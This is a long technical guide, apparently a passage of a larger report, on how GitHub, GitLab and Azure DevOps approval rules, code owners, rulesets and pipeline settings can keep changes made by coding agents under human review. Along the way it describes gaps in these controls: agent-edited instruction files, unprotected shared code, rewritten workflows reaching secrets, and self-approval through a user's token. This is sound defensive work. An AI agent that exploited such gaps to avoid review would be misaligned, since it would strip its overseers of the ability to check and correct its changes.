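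GitHub's automatic hold doesn't cover private repositories, where a company would normally keep its invoicing code, or GitHub Enterprise Server, which organizations run on their own machines. A public project also can't rely on it to catch an agent's mistakes. Copilot's combined test workflow, for example, might expose the preview key without looking like an attack. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), GitHub hasn't disclosed what makes a run suspicious or how many false alarms it expects.

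TechRepublic advises projects to decide in advance who reviews held runs and what they check, including who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. It recommends passing unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue. Ana could use the same list before she approves the run on Copilot's pull request, but she'd also need to check the tests, since a test can delete invoices without any change to the workflow.

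## Code owners and rulesets around sensitive files on GitHub

Approval from anyone with write permission is enough for most of Ana's repository, but some files need a particular reviewer. If an agent changes the code that checks passwords, approval from a colleague who works on security is worth more than Ben's. GitHub can require different reviewers depending on which files a pull request changes, using either a CODEOWNERS file or rulesets.

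### How a CODEOWNERS file works

A CODEOWNERS file is a plain text file in the repository. Each line gives a path pattern, such as `/docs/`, followed by the users or teams who own the matching files. When a pull request changes those files, GitHub requests a review from the owners. If the pull request is a draft, such as one from Copilot, GitHub sends the request only after someone marks it as ready.

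If several lines in a CODEOWNERS file match the same file, only the last one applies. In an example from GitHub's *About code owners*, one line names default owners for everything and a later line names an owner for JavaScript files. GitHub then asks only the JavaScript owner to review a pull request that changes only JavaScript. To give a file two owners, a team has to put both on the same line, and either can approve. A line with a path but no owner leaves the files there without an owner, so anyone with write permission can approve changes to them.

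GitHub uses the copy of CODEOWNERS on the pull request's base branch. If an agent's pull request deletes the line that assigns the login code to the security team, the line still applies to that pull request. Once the deletion merges, later changes to the login code no longer need the security team's approval, so the CODEOWNERS file needs a code owner too.

Every code owner must have write permission. A team must also be visible and have its own write permission, even if all its members already have it. If an owner doesn't qualify, GitHub assigns nobody. It also skips any line with invalid syntax. A path can lose its protection when an administrator changes a team's access, even if nobody edits CODEOWNERS. GitHub highlights errors when someone views the file, so the file is worth opening after a change to it or to the teams.

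A code owner's approval is mandatory only if an administrator requires code owner review in a branch protection rule or ruleset. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* calls CODEOWNERS "advisory only" without that requirement. In that case, GitHub would still ask the security team to review a login change, but Ana could merge it with Ben's approval before the team replied.

### An owners file for Ana's company

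Suppose Ana's company has a security team and a platform team, which looks after the servers and the automated workflows. Its file could look like this:

```
/src/auth/            @acme/security
/infra/               @acme/platform
/.github/             @acme/platform
AGENTS.md             @acme/platform
CLAUDE.md             @acme/platform
SKILL.md              @acme/platform
mcp.json              @acme/platform
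.mcp.json             @acme/platform
/.github/CODEOWNERS   @acme/security
```

The `/.github/` line covers the workflow files and `copilot-instructions.md`. The lines without a slash match those file names in any folder. The last line assigns CODEOWNERS to the security team instead of the platform team, so the people who maintain the workflows can't approve a change to the ownership rules.

The first and fourth lines both match an `AGENTS.md` file inside `/src/auth/`. Because the fourth line comes later, the platform team owns the file and the security team doesn't. Moving the `/src/auth/` line below the fourth would reverse that. Listing both teams on one line would let either approve, so a CODEOWNERS file can't require approval from both for a single file.

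If the second line read `/infra/*`, it would cover files directly inside that folder but not those in its subfolders. Patterns are case sensitive, and an exclamation mark doesn't exclude a path as it does in some similar file formats.

GitHub looks for CODEOWNERS in `.github/`, then in the repository's root folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If a team keeps its file in the root folder and protects only that copy, a new file in `.github/` would override it once merged. GitHub says the most secure setup is to keep the file in `.github/` and assign an owner to either the file or the whole folder.

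### One pull request in two protected areas

Ana asks Copilot to keep login sessions in a new database. Its pull request changes `/src/auth/session.py` and `/infra/database.tf`. The repository requires one approval and code owner review, so someone on the security team and someone on the platform team must approve the pull request. Ben belongs to neither team. His approval counts toward the required number, but the pull request can't merge until both teams have approved.

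One approval from someone on both teams would presumably satisfy both lines, so a company that wants two reviewers should check that the teams don't overlap too much.

Suppose Ana is the only member of the platform team. If another company's agent had opened the pull request from its own bot account, she could approve it as the platform owner. If the agent had used her login, nobody could give the approval that the `/infra/` line requires, and only someone with an exemption could merge the pull request. Copilot's pull request may have the same problem, since it is unclear whether the person who requested it can approve it as a code owner.

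Adding a second owner solves this. If CODEOWNERS lists a team, an administrator can add Ben to the team without editing the file. If it lists Ana personally, the change adding Ben has to be merged first, because GitHub doesn't apply a new CODEOWNERS line to the pull request that adds it. If Ana is also the only owner of CODEOWNERS itself, Ben should open that pull request and Ana should approve it, since she can't approve her own.

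### Rulesets that depend on file paths

In November 2025, GitHub (2025) added a ruleset condition that requires approvals from named teams for changes to chosen files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release in February and includes the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files.

This rule can do several things that CODEOWNERS can't. An administrator can name up to 15 teams, such as both the security and platform teams for the `AGENTS.md` file in `/src/auth/`, and require as many as ten approvals from each. If the required number of approvals is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request for visibility but doesn't wait for its approval. Patterns can use an exclamation mark to exclude files. Because the rule is part of the settings, a pull request can't edit it, and an organization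 can apply it to many repositories.

CODEOWNERS remains useful because it can name individuals, which the newer rule can't, and because it shows developers who is responsible for a file. GitHub recommends using the two together.

Requiring two approvals from the security team also prevents a member who asked an agent for a login change from being the only one on the team to approve it. Members then need approval from two colleagues for login changes they write by hand, but that is easier to accept for a few sensitive folders than for the whole repository.

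Push rulesets can block a change before it reaches GitHub, and therefore before review. The "Restrict file paths" rule rejects a push if any of its commits changes a listed path. The rule applies to every branch of the repository and to its forks, and it can list up to 200 paths.

| Control | Effect | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Required code owner review | Blocks the merge until an owner of each owned file approves | Public repositories on any plan; private ones on Pro, Team and Enterprise |
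| Required reviewer rule | Blocks the merge until enough members of the named teams approve | Only repositories that belong to an organization: public ones on any plan, private ones on Team and Enterprise Cloud |
| Restrict file paths | Rejects the push | Private and internal repositories, from the Team plan up |

Organization-wide rulesets have also been available on the Team plan since June 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Push rulesets don't cover public projects, which have to rely on the other two controls.

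The difference in timing matters most for workflow files, because an edited workflow can run before a code owner approves the merge. A push rule on `/.github/workflows/` prevents this, but it also stops people from proposing improvements to workflows. The platform team would therefore need an exemption, and an agent using a platform engineer's login would also be exempt.

A push rule can also block changes unrelated to the protected file. If an agent fixes an invoice rounding bug and edits a protected workflow file in the same commit, GitHub rejects both changes. The agent has to remove the workflow edit and push again. For `AGENTS.md`, which developers should be able to improve, a review requirement is usually the better choice.

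### Protected files in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has a separate protection for agents that run in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in public preview since June 2026. A team describes a recurring task, such as updating the documentation, in ordinary language, and GitHub turns the description into an Actions workflow that runs a coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that GitHub exports the agent's commits as a patch instead of letting the agent push them. A separate job with its own permissions then checks the patch and opens the pull request. By default, this job refuses any patch that touches a protected file.

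The default list includes CODEOWNERS, agent instruction files, files that list dependencies, and everything in `.github/` or any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. It also includes `README.md`, because agents often read it for context. The restriction applies only to one workflow's agent, so it is less disruptive than requiring an owner's review for every README edit, which would annoy most teams.

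A team can choose what happens when the job finds a protected file:

- `blocked`, the default, stops the output with an error.
- `fallback-to-issue` creates an issue in which a person can review the change and decide whether to apply it.
- `allowed` lets the change through.

The team can also exempt particular files, for example so that an agent whose job is to maintain the changelog can edit it.

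The default list doesn't cover a company's own sensitive source files, such as those in `/src/auth/`. A workflow can protect them with `allowed-files`, which blocks changes outside a stated set of paths. A documentation agent restricted to `docs/**` couldn't change the login code, even by mistake. These protections don't apply to Copilot cloud agent or to an agent on Ana's laptop.

### Files that tell agents what to do

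GitHub advises companies to require human review for agent configuration, because one changed instruction can affect many later sessions. For example, an agent might add a line to `AGENTS.md` telling agents to skip tests for small fixes. The line would break nothing when it merged, but every agent that read the file afterwards might test less. Copilot's reviewer also reads the file, so the line could influence both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it.

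Skill files and MCP configuration files need the same care. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and `mcp.json` lists the servers that provide them. One added entry could connect an agent to a customer database. GitHub also recommends protecting `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, the workflow that prepares the environment before Copilot starts.

GitHub's guidance recommends rulesets for these files, while its tutorial on guardrails recommends CODEOWNERS with required owner review. Either can keep unreviewed changes from being merged. But GitHub's claim that changes then need human review "before taking effect" is too strong, because an unmerged edit can affect Copilot's review of the same pull request.

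A company can publish a registry of approved MCP servers and tell its tools to use only those. GitHub acknowledges that the check compares server names, that people can get around it, and that it doesn't apply to Copilot cloud agent. GitHub calls rulesets on `mcp.json` the main technical control, except for the cloud agent, so an administrator has to control that agent's servers separately through the agent's settings.

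Support for the instruction files also varies between agents and code editors, so a rule in `CLAUDE.md` may have no effect on another company's agent. Even an agent that reads the file may ignore it, and GitHub suggests checking session transcripts to see whether it did. GitHub also suggests an alert for when an agent changes workflows, instructions or MCP files. The audit log alone doesn't show which files changed, so a team has to combine it with other event data to create this alert.

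### Apps as code owners

In *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, GitHub staff answered that CODEOWNERS doesn't support apps, though the company might consider it later. GitHub's current documentation still describes only users and teams as owners, so Osterman's advice to list an app's bot in CODEOWNERS is doubtful.

Most people asking GitHub to let apps be code owners want to automate routine approvals. One developer had written an app that merged minor changes once they passed their tests and left bigger ones to the owners. It worked in a test repository but failed in the real one, which had a CODEOWNERS file. The developer blamed gaps in GitHub's documentation and bugs for one or two weeks of lost work. Others wanted to approve library updates automatically or to list CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, as a code owner. Some asked GitHub to at least let apps join teams, which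 could then be listed as owners.

These are reasonable requests, and a team can meet some of them by leaving low-risk files without an owner. But the restriction is useful for sensitive files. If only people own `/src/auth/`, an approval from an app shouldn't satisfy the owner requirement there, even if someone sets Copilot's path limit too loosely.

A rule that only people can be code owners must also cover the members of every owning team, because a machine user with write permission can be a code owner. One participant in the discussion said the restriction on apps was forcing a company to keep its old service accounts. An agent with Ana's token is harder to exclude because it approves as Ana.

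Even if every code owner is a person, a pull request written by an agent could merge with only one person involved. Suppose Ana owns the login code in `/src/auth/` and asks Copilot to change it, and Copilot's reviewer supplies the one required approval. The pull request can then merge if GitHub accepts Ana's own approval as the code owner's. Excluding `/src/auth/` from Copilot's approvals prevents this, as does requiring approval from two people on the security team.

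### Exempting Copilot from a ruleset

Some rules block an agent for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code, as required signatures once did with Copilot's agent. In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* announced that administrators could exempt Copilot from selected rulesets while keeping the same rules for people.

The exemption applies to an entire ruleset, not to individual rules. If a ruleset requires signed commits and also restricts which files anyone may update, exempting Copilot to solve the signing problem could also remove the file restrictions. It is safer to put the rule that Copilot can't follow in a separate ruleset.

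Copilot now signs its commits, so a team that exempted it only because they were unsigned should remove the exemption. According to GitHub's tutorial, Copilot may still have trouble with other rules about commit details, which could include a required format for commit messages or a company pattern for email addresses. The exemption is still useful for teams with such rules.

Copilot can't push to the default branch or merge pull requests, so exempting it from a merge rule has limited effect. When a person merges Copilot's work, the platform should check that person's permissions, not Copilot's. Exempting Copilot from a push rule is more serious, because it does push commits to other branches. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent as working inside an organization's existing guardrails, but that is true only of rulesets that nobody has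 exempted it from.

On branches that require signed commits, only a pull request's author can squash and merge it (combine its commits into one) on GitHub's website. Copilot is the author of its own pull requests but can't merge them, so Ana would apparently have to choose another merge method or squash the commits on her own machine.

### How public projects use CODEOWNERS

*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found a CODEOWNERS file in 675. Errors made 30 of those files invalid. The study then analyzed 844,492 pull requests from a random sample of 222 active projects with valid files. The data ends in October 2024, so it mostly describes code review before agents opened many pull requests.

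Most of the files were much simpler than the one for Ana's company. Half had at most two rules, and 40% had only one. About 64% included a `*` rule, which gives every file in the repository an owner unless a later rule overrides it. Only 16 of the 645 valid files had a separate rule for `/.github/CODEOWNERS`, and 14 had one for `/.github/workflows/`, although broader rules may have covered these paths in the other files.

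A listed owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of all the pull requests. That figure is too low because GitHub hides team membership, so the researchers had to count an owner as absent whenever a team owned the files. Two thirds of the pull requests that touched owned files touched only team-owned files.

A better measure comes from 120 projects that each had at least ten pull requests in files with an individual owner. In the median project, an owner had approved 41% of these pull requests, and in 15 projects, at least 90%. Lulla and colleagues couldn't see which projects required owner approval, so the lower figures don't show that the requirement fails. Many projects probably use CODEOWNERS only to suggest reviewers.

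The study also compared the year before each project adopted CODEOWNERS with the year after. In the projects that named individuals, those owners' review activity rose by 61%, while the number of pull requests rose by 27%. Total review activity per pull request hardly changed, but the owners' share of it rose from 20% to 25%, and the developers who had written much of the code did less.

CODEOWNERS showed little sign of slowing projects down. The trend in merge times turned downward in 19.3% of projects and upward in 13%, with no statistically significant change in most of the rest. The researchers had no comparable group of projects without the file, so they can't rule out other causes.

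The median project named just one individual code owner. If a team requires owner approval and its login code has one owner, ten agent tasks that touch that code all wait for the same person, who may start approving them without reading much. Teams should add owners before they let agents work heavily in protected folders.

### Harmful changes in unprotected files

Path rules protect only the files they list. Suppose the login code uses a general function in `/src/utils/text.py` to compare two strings. An agent working on customer search changes that function to ignore capital letters, and the login system starts accepting passwords typed in the wrong case. The pull request doesn't touch `/src/auth/`, which the security team owns, so GitHub doesn't request the team's review and approval from a reviewer outside the team is enough.

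The same can happen if an agent deletes a login test from `/tests/`, or writes a new login page in a folder that didn't exist when the team wrote its owners file. An agent can make these changes without intending to avoid the rules. Agents often edit several parts of a repository to finish one task, and a shared function is a natural place to fix a problem.

Lulla and colleagues found that in projects whose code owners files covered at most a tenth of the code, only 11% of pull requests touched an owned file. The other 89% depended on whatever general review the project had.

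Ana's company could add the login tests and the functions the login code relies on to its owners file, and update the list when the code moves. It could also put a `*` line at the top with all its developers as owners. Every file without a more specific line would then need a person's approval, even where Copilot's approval counts. The `*` line wouldn't bring in the security team, so Ben would still have to notice that the search change affects passwords, or a required login test would have to catch it.

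## GitLab: approval rules for merge requests written by agents

When someone asks one of GitLab's agents for a change, GitLab names that person as the author of the merge request, so they can't approve it, just as they can't approve code they wrote themselves. GitHub instead names Copilot as the author of the pull requests it opens and uses a special rule to keep the requester's approval from counting. On GitLab, this safeguard works only if the project requires approvals, which takes a paid plan.

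### What each plan can enforce

GitLab has three plans: Free, Premium and Ultimate. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* explains that on the Free plan, anyone with at least the Developer role can approve a merge request, but approvals are optional. Ana could therefore merge an agent's work without Ben. The paid plans add these controls:

| Control | Lowest plan | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A required number of approvals | Premium | None until someone sets it |
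| Authors can't approve their own merge requests | Premium | On |
| People who added commits can't approve | Premium | Off |
| New changes remove earlier approvals | Premium | On |
| Nobody can edit the approval rules on a single merge request | Premium | Off |
| Code Owner approval | Premium | Off |
| Approval policies based on security scans | Ultimate | None until someone writes one |

An approval rule lists people or groups and sets how many of them must approve, up to 100. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*, one approval counts toward every rule that lists the approver. If a rule lists a group, only the group's direct members can approve.

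If a rule requires more approvals than it has approvers, GitLab accepts the missing approvals from anyone in the project with the Developer role or higher. For example, if a rule requires two approvals but lists only Ben, the other approval could come from an agent's account with that role. Listing at least as many approvers as required approvals prevents this.

GitLab normally removes Ben's approval if the agent changes the code afterwards, a protection that is optional on GitHub. GitLab compares the diff before and after each push, so updating the branch from main needn't cancel his approval if the proposed changes stay the same. A project can instead keep all approvals, or remove only those of code owners whose files changed.

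GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* warns that, by default, authors can override the ban on self-approval by editing the approval rules on their own merge request. A user reported this problem in GitLab's *Merge Request Approval Process*, which GitLab closed in April 2020 because of a change in version 12.8. But the current documentation still says authors can edit these rules by default, so a team that relies on the ban should turn on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests". If the owner of a top-level group turns this setting on there, project Maintainers can't turn it off.

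GitLab can also require approvers to enter a password or sign in through their company's single sign-on before each approval. GitLab describes this as a form of electronic signature, but it might also stop an agent that has only a user's token from approving as that user.

On GitLab's Ultimate tier, a security team can write approval policies for all projects or a chosen group of them. A policy can require the security team's approval if a scan finds a new vulnerability, for example. GitLab requires the approval until the pipeline, a set of automated jobs, has finished, then checks whether the results still call for it. If an agent's change never goes through the scans, the security team has to approve it.

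### Sections in the CODEOWNERS file

GitLab reads the CODEOWNERS file from the target branch, as GitHub does. It requires the owners' approval only if that branch is protected and has Code Owner approval turned on.

The main difference from GitHub's file is that GitLab's can have sections. The last matching line wins within each section, but every section with a match needs its own approval. Ana's company could write:

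```
[Security][2]
/src/auth/    @acme/security

[Agent files]
AGENTS.md     @acme/platform
```

A change to `/src/auth/AGENTS.md` would then need two approvals from the security team and one from the platform team. On GitHub, the company would need a ruleset to require both teams. In GitLab, a caret before a section's name makes its approval optional.

According to GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, GitLab automatically approves the requirement on a CODEOWNERS line if all of that line's owners have lost access to the project. But the page also says these rules "are still honored" on branches that require Code Owner approval. It isn't clear which applies, so a team should check its listed owners whenever somebody leaves.

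GitLab's *Code Owners* lists the places where GitLab looks for the `CODEOWNERS` file, starting with the root folder. A company that keeps its file in `.gitlab/` should therefore also assign an owner to `/CODEOWNERS` and `/docs/CODEOWNERS`, so that nobody can override its file by adding another in either place without review.

Accounts with permission to push directly to main can skip merge requests and therefore Code Owner approval. Companies often grant this permission to automation, but an agent that only opens merge requests doesn't need it.

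### Why Ana is the author of the agent's work

GitLab sells its AI features under the name GitLab Duo. According to GitLab, Ana can start the coding agent by assigning it an issue or mentioning it in a discussion. The agent works through a service account, an account that is used by software and that nobody can sign in to. GitLab calls the agent's task a flow. When someone enables the flow, GitLab creates the account and gives it the Developer role in the project.

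When a user starts a flow, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but also contains the user's ID. GitLab calls this a composite identity. The agent can use a resource only if both it and the user have access (GitLab, 2025). An agent started by a Maintainer still has only the Developer role, and it can't open a project that the Maintainer can't open.

GitLab's developer page *Composite Identity* states that the "MR author must always be the human user" (MR stands for merge request). The page explains that a person could otherwise approve changes their own agent had made.

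GitLab justifies the rule in the user version of *Composite identity* by citing security and accounting standards that separate writing a change from approving it. For these purposes, it considers prompting an AI "equivalent to writing the code yourself". In the SLSA standard's terms, that makes Ana the uploader and Ben the second person.

Each Git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who last applied it. When Ana's agent pushes commits with Git, GitLab records the service account as the author and Ana as the committer. The history therefore shows that software wrote the code, and the optional ban on approvals by committers still applies to Ana.

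Since version 19.3, an audit log entry also gives the service account's name followed by "on behalf of" and Ana's username. An investigator may have to combine several records, because GitLab deletes the agent's sessions after a set period and some of the relevant events don't cover Git operations such as copying a repository.

### Agents outside the composite identity

Scheduled automations run without a human user. Their service account is both author and committer of the commits, and its role is the only limit on what the automation can do. If the service account is also the author of the merge request, the person who set up the schedule could approve it, since GitLab documents no rule against this. GitHub names the automation's creator as the author, which seems safer. A GitLab team can involve a second person by requiring two approvals from a group of people.

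Agents from other companies also use composite identity if they run as external agents on GitLab's platform. Ana's approval then doesn't help, just as with Duo. GitHub, by contrast, hasn't made clear whether its requester rule covers Claude and Codex. But a company can give an agent an ordinary service account instead. If that account opens the merge request without a composite identity, Ana isn't the author, so the ban on self-approval doesn't apply to her. GitLab recommends composite identity for all AI activity that changes anything on the platform, but an administrator can't turn it on from the page where service accounts are created.

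GitLab used to call the service account the "primary author" and the person the secondary one, but has since reversed the two. A company that runs an older, self-hosted version of GitLab should check which name appears by opening a small merge request in a test project.

### Ana and Ben's approvals on GitLab

Suppose the project is on Premium and requires one approval, and Ana and Ben both have the Developer role. Nobody has edited the rules on the merge request.

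| Case | Default settings | With approvals by committers turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Ana starts the agent and approves | Doesn't count, because she is the author | Doesn't count |
| Ana starts the agent and Ben approves | Counts | Counts |
| The agent changes the code after Ben approves | GitLab removes his approval | GitLab removes his approval |
| Ben asks the agent for a further change, then approves | Counts | Shouldn't count, because Ben is the committer |
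| A scheduled automation opens the merge request and Ana approves | No documented rule against it | No documented rule against it |

GitHub's two optional settings don't cover Ben's further change. On GitLab, he might click a button that has Duo carry out his own review comment. GitLab says Duo then changes the code, pushes a commit and marks the discussion as resolved. Because Ben started that task, he becomes the committer, and GitLab's optional setting should exclude him from approving the merge request.

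In a two-person team, nobody could then approve, because Ana is the author and Ben is a committer. They can avoid this if Ben writes the comment and Ana clicks the button. She becomes the committer of the new change, and Ben can still review it.

The optional setting may miss some commits that an agent makes through GitLab's website or API. GitLab may sign these itself and replace the committer's name with its own, in which case it checks the commit author's email address instead. If the author is the service account, Ben could presumably still approve. Ana still can't, because she remains the author of the merge request.

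### AI reviewers and service accounts as approvers

GitLab's *Code Review Flow* describes an AI reviewer that comments on merge requests. It doesn't mention approvals, and GitLab has no documented setting that would let the reviewer's approval count, whereas GitHub can count Copilot's.

In the proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, GitLab considers letting each organization decide whether Duo's approval counts, is required in addition to people's, or is only advice. It suggests advice only for regulated companies. Duo could also request changes, and its objection would stand until it had checked the corrections or someone with permission overrode it.

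For now, if a project requires people to resolve every discussion before merging, Duo's comments still block the merge just as a colleague's would, according to GitLab's *MR Code review*. But Ana can mark them as resolved without changing anything, so the requirement doesn't ensure that anyone dealt with them.

An ordinary service account with the Developer role can probably give an approval that counts, at least where the rules accept any eligible user. GitLab determines eligibility by role and membership, and it documents no exclusion for service accounts. It advises teams that automate approvals to wait until GitLab has processed the latest commits, because it may otherwise remove the approval.

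It is less clear whether a Duo agent could approve a merge request, because its token's restricted permissions may not allow it. If they do, GitLab might record the approval under the service account or under the person who started the agent. In the second case, an agent started by Ben could approve Ana's merge request in his name.

Code Owners must meet the same role and membership conditions, so a service account could probably be one. GitLab's agents already have the Developer role that Code Owners need. A team that wants people to approve should name a group that contains only people, both in its approval rules and in CODEOWNERS, and check the members list after enabling a new agent.

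### Pipelines on an agent's changes

An agent's work involves at least two sets of automated jobs. The agent runs as a job, and the project's pipeline tests the code the agent pushes.

*GitLab 19.6* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a safeguard for the agent's own job, released in November. Previously, if no sandbox was available, the job ran without isolation and GitLab only displayed a warning. Teams can now have the job stop instead, which Cornelißen recommends. The same release added a `/goal` command that lets an agent commit, push and open merge requests without asking for permission at each step.

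GitLab documents no equivalent of the approval GitHub requires before workflows run on Copilot's changes. A developer's push normally starts the project's pipeline. GitLab's description of composite identity is unclear on whether an agent's push does the same, so a team should try it in a test project. Until then, it is safer to assume the agent's code will run before anyone has read it.

The company can still limit what that code can reach by storing the preview website's cloud key as a protected variable, which GitLab normally gives only to pipelines on protected branches and tags. The agent's new branch usually isn't protected, so its jobs don't get the key even if the agent rewrites them. Without the key, the jobs can't publish a preview, so the finance team can't see one before the merge. If a team protects every branch with a broad name pattern, the agent's jobs can get the key again.

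Making the preview a manual job does not reliably solve that. The job waits until someone starts it, but the instruction to wait is in `.gitlab-ci.yml`, which the agent can edit in its merge request. The agent may also be able to start the job itself, because developers normally can, and GitLab lets outside agents change pipelines through its MCP server.

A protected environment, another paid feature, is a firmer limit. The project's settings list the people who may deploy to it, and the company can restrict the key to jobs that use that environment. One of those people then has to start the job, and if the agent removes the environment from the job, the job doesn't get the key.

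A manual job doesn't necessarily block the merge, because GitLab may treat a job that nobody has started as optional, depending on how the team defines it. A team that wants the preview to run before the merge has to make the job mandatory and require a successful pipeline for merging.

### Gaps that users and researchers reported

The optional ban on approvals by committers has a weakness that predates agents. Rebasing a branch, which moves it onto a newer version of main, rewrites its commits and changes their committer. Suppose Ben adds a line to Ana's merge request and Ana then has the agent rebase it. GitLab makes Ana the committer of the rebased commits, so Ben may be able to approve his own line.

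GitLab's *Introduce option to prevent approvals by commit authors* mentions rebases by service accounts and proposes a setting that would also stop commit authors from approving. An earlier request for this setting includes a screenshot from February 2020. GitLab's current list of approval settings doesn't include it. After an agent rebases a branch, the team should therefore check who wrote the commits and ask someone else to approve.

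GitLab also fixed at least four security flaws in its approval rules in 2026. The details come from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6883* (2026), Vulners' *CVE-2026-6063*, Enginsight's *CVE-2026-13113* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7487* (2026).

| Flaw | Effect | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6883, published in May | A user could avoid approval requirements because GitLab hadn't properly removed old policy records | 18.9.7, 18.10.6 and 18.11.3 |
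| CVE-2026-6063 | A user with the Developer role could remove Code Owner approval rules from a merge request | 18.9.7, 18.10.6 and 18.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-13113, published in July | A timing fault could let a user merge into a protected branch without the required approvals | 19.0.5, 19.1.3 and 19.2.1 |
| CVE-2026-7487, published in August | An author with the low-level Reporter role could reset a merge request's approval rules | 19.1.7, 19.2.5 and 19.3.1 |

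None of these flaws was specific to agents, and two have low severity scores. The one involving the Developer role is the most relevant because GitLab gives its agents that role. Self-hosted GitLab installations have all four fixes if they run version 19.3.1 or later.

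## Azure DevOps and Bitbucket: approval rules for agent changes

The approval rules on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket don't distinguish between coding agents and people. Whether Ana can approve a change she asked for therefore depends on whose account the agent used, as it does for most agents on GitHub. GitLab's own agents avoid this problem by making Ana the author. Azure DevOps can still enforce quite strict conditions. The hosted version of Bitbucket warns about unmet conditions but doesn't enforce them unless the company pays for the Premium plan.

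### Votes and "requestors" in Azure Repos

Azure Repos, the part of Azure DevOps that stores code, sets merge conditions through branch policies. According to Microsoft's guide, a branch with a required policy accepts changes only through pull requests, except from accounts with permission to bypass the policies. The main policy sets a minimum number of approving votes. A vote to wait or reject blocks the merge unless an administrator has allowed merges despite such votes.

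Microsoft uses "requestor" in the option "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" to mean the account that created the pull request, not the person who asked an agent for the change. With the option off, the creator can still vote, but the vote doesn't count. Ana's vote therefore doesn't count if the agent opened the pull request as her, but it does if the agent used its own account.

By default, anyone who can push to the head branch can add commits and then vote on them. An administrator can block the most recent pusher from approving, even when requestors are allowed to approve their own changes.

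Administrators also choose what happens to earlier votes after a new push. Azure Repos calls each pushed version of the pull request an iteration.

| Setting | Effect if the agent pushes after Ben approves |
|---|---|
| Reset all approval votes | Removes Ben's approval but keeps votes to wait or reject |
| Reset all code reviewer votes | Removes every vote, including objections |
| Require at least one approval on the last iteration | Someone must approve the latest push |
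| Require at least one approval on every iteration | Someone must approve the latest push, and people can't approve their own earlier pushes |

The first setting suits agents better than the second. If Ben rejects the invoicing fix and the agent pushes a trivial correction, the second setting removes his rejection, and any other eligible colleague can then approve the pull request.

The last setting covers a case that the rule against approval by the most recent pusher misses. If Ben adds a line to the fix and the agent then tidies the formatting, Ben is no longer the most recent pusher, so his vote could count even though nobody else has approved his line. The last setting requires another person to approve. Microsoft lists it for version 2022.1 and later of Azure DevOps Server, which companies run on their own machines, so a team on the hosted service should check that the option appears.

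Microsoft (2026) says that administrators often misconfigure settings such as how pushes after approval are handled, and that settings drift when people manage many repositories by hand. On the hosted service, the command `az repos policy list` shows whether each policy is on and whether it can block a merge. In the sample output in Microsoft's guide, four policies are on for the main branch, but only the one that sets a minimum number of reviewers can block a merge.

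### Required reviewers for sensitive paths

Azure Repos can protect sensitive files with its "Automatically included reviewers" policy, which adds chosen people or groups as reviewers on pull requests that change certain paths. An administrator can make their approval mandatory. The policy is part of the branch's settings, so an agent can't change it by editing a file in its pull request.

If the policy names individuals, all of them must approve. If it names several groups, one member of each must approve. Ana's company could require an approval from both the security and platform teams for an `AGENTS.md` file, which a single line in GitHub's CODEOWNERS file can't do. If the policy names only one group, the company can require approvals from several of that group's members.

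Azure Repos path patterns also differ from GitHub's. They are case-insensitive, and `/infra/*` covers subfolders. Azure Repos ignores any path that doesn't start with a slash or a wildcard, so a policy for `/infra/*;src/auth/*` protects the files in `infra` but not those in `src/auth`.

The path policy has its own option to let requestors approve, separate from the one in the minimum-reviewer policy. Suppose Ana joins the security team and her agent opens a login change under her name. If an administrator has turned on the option only in the path policy, Ana's vote satisfies the security requirement and Ben's vote supplies the general approval. The change can then merge without anyone else on the security team seeing it. Leaving the option off in both policies is safer.

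### Builds that wait for a person

A build validation policy requires a pipeline, such as one that runs the project's tests, to succeed before the merge. The build can start automatically after each push or wait for someone to start it. An administrator can make a result expire when main changes, either immediately or after a set number of hours. Expiry matters more if several agents work at once.

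The manual start is the closest equivalent to GitHub's hold on workflow runs, but it applies to everyone's pull requests. Ana's team could run the unit tests automatically and start the preview of the invoicing system by hand. If both builds are required, the pull request can't merge until someone starts the preview and it succeeds. Because the manual start is set in the branch policy, the agent can't remove it by rewriting a pipeline file.

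However, the manual setting controls only the build that the policy starts. Teams often run pipelines on development branches too, and if the preview pipeline starts on every push to a branch, the agent's code will run before anyone has looked at it. An agent with permission to start builds could presumably start the manual one as well. So the cloud key needs separate protection, as on the other platforms.

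### Permission to skip the policies

Azure Repos has two bypass permissions. One lets an account complete a pull request that doesn't meet the policies, and the other lets it push straight to a protected branch. An administrator can grant either for a project, a repository or a single branch.

The permission to push is riskier for an agent, because a mistaken push to main creates no pull request for Ben to read. An agent that uses Ana's account may share her permissions. If she administers the project, the agent may also be able to change the policies themselves through Microsoft's command-line tool. An account used for everyday agent work shouldn't have these permissions, even if its owner occasionally needs them. Ana could keep a separate account for administration.

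### Which agents open pull requests in Azure Repos

Copilot cloud agent works with repositories on GitHub. In December 2025, users could hand it a task from Azure Boards, the planning tool in Azure DevOps, but the code had to be on GitHub (Microsoft, 2025). The resulting pull request is reviewed on GitHub, so GitHub's requester rule applies.

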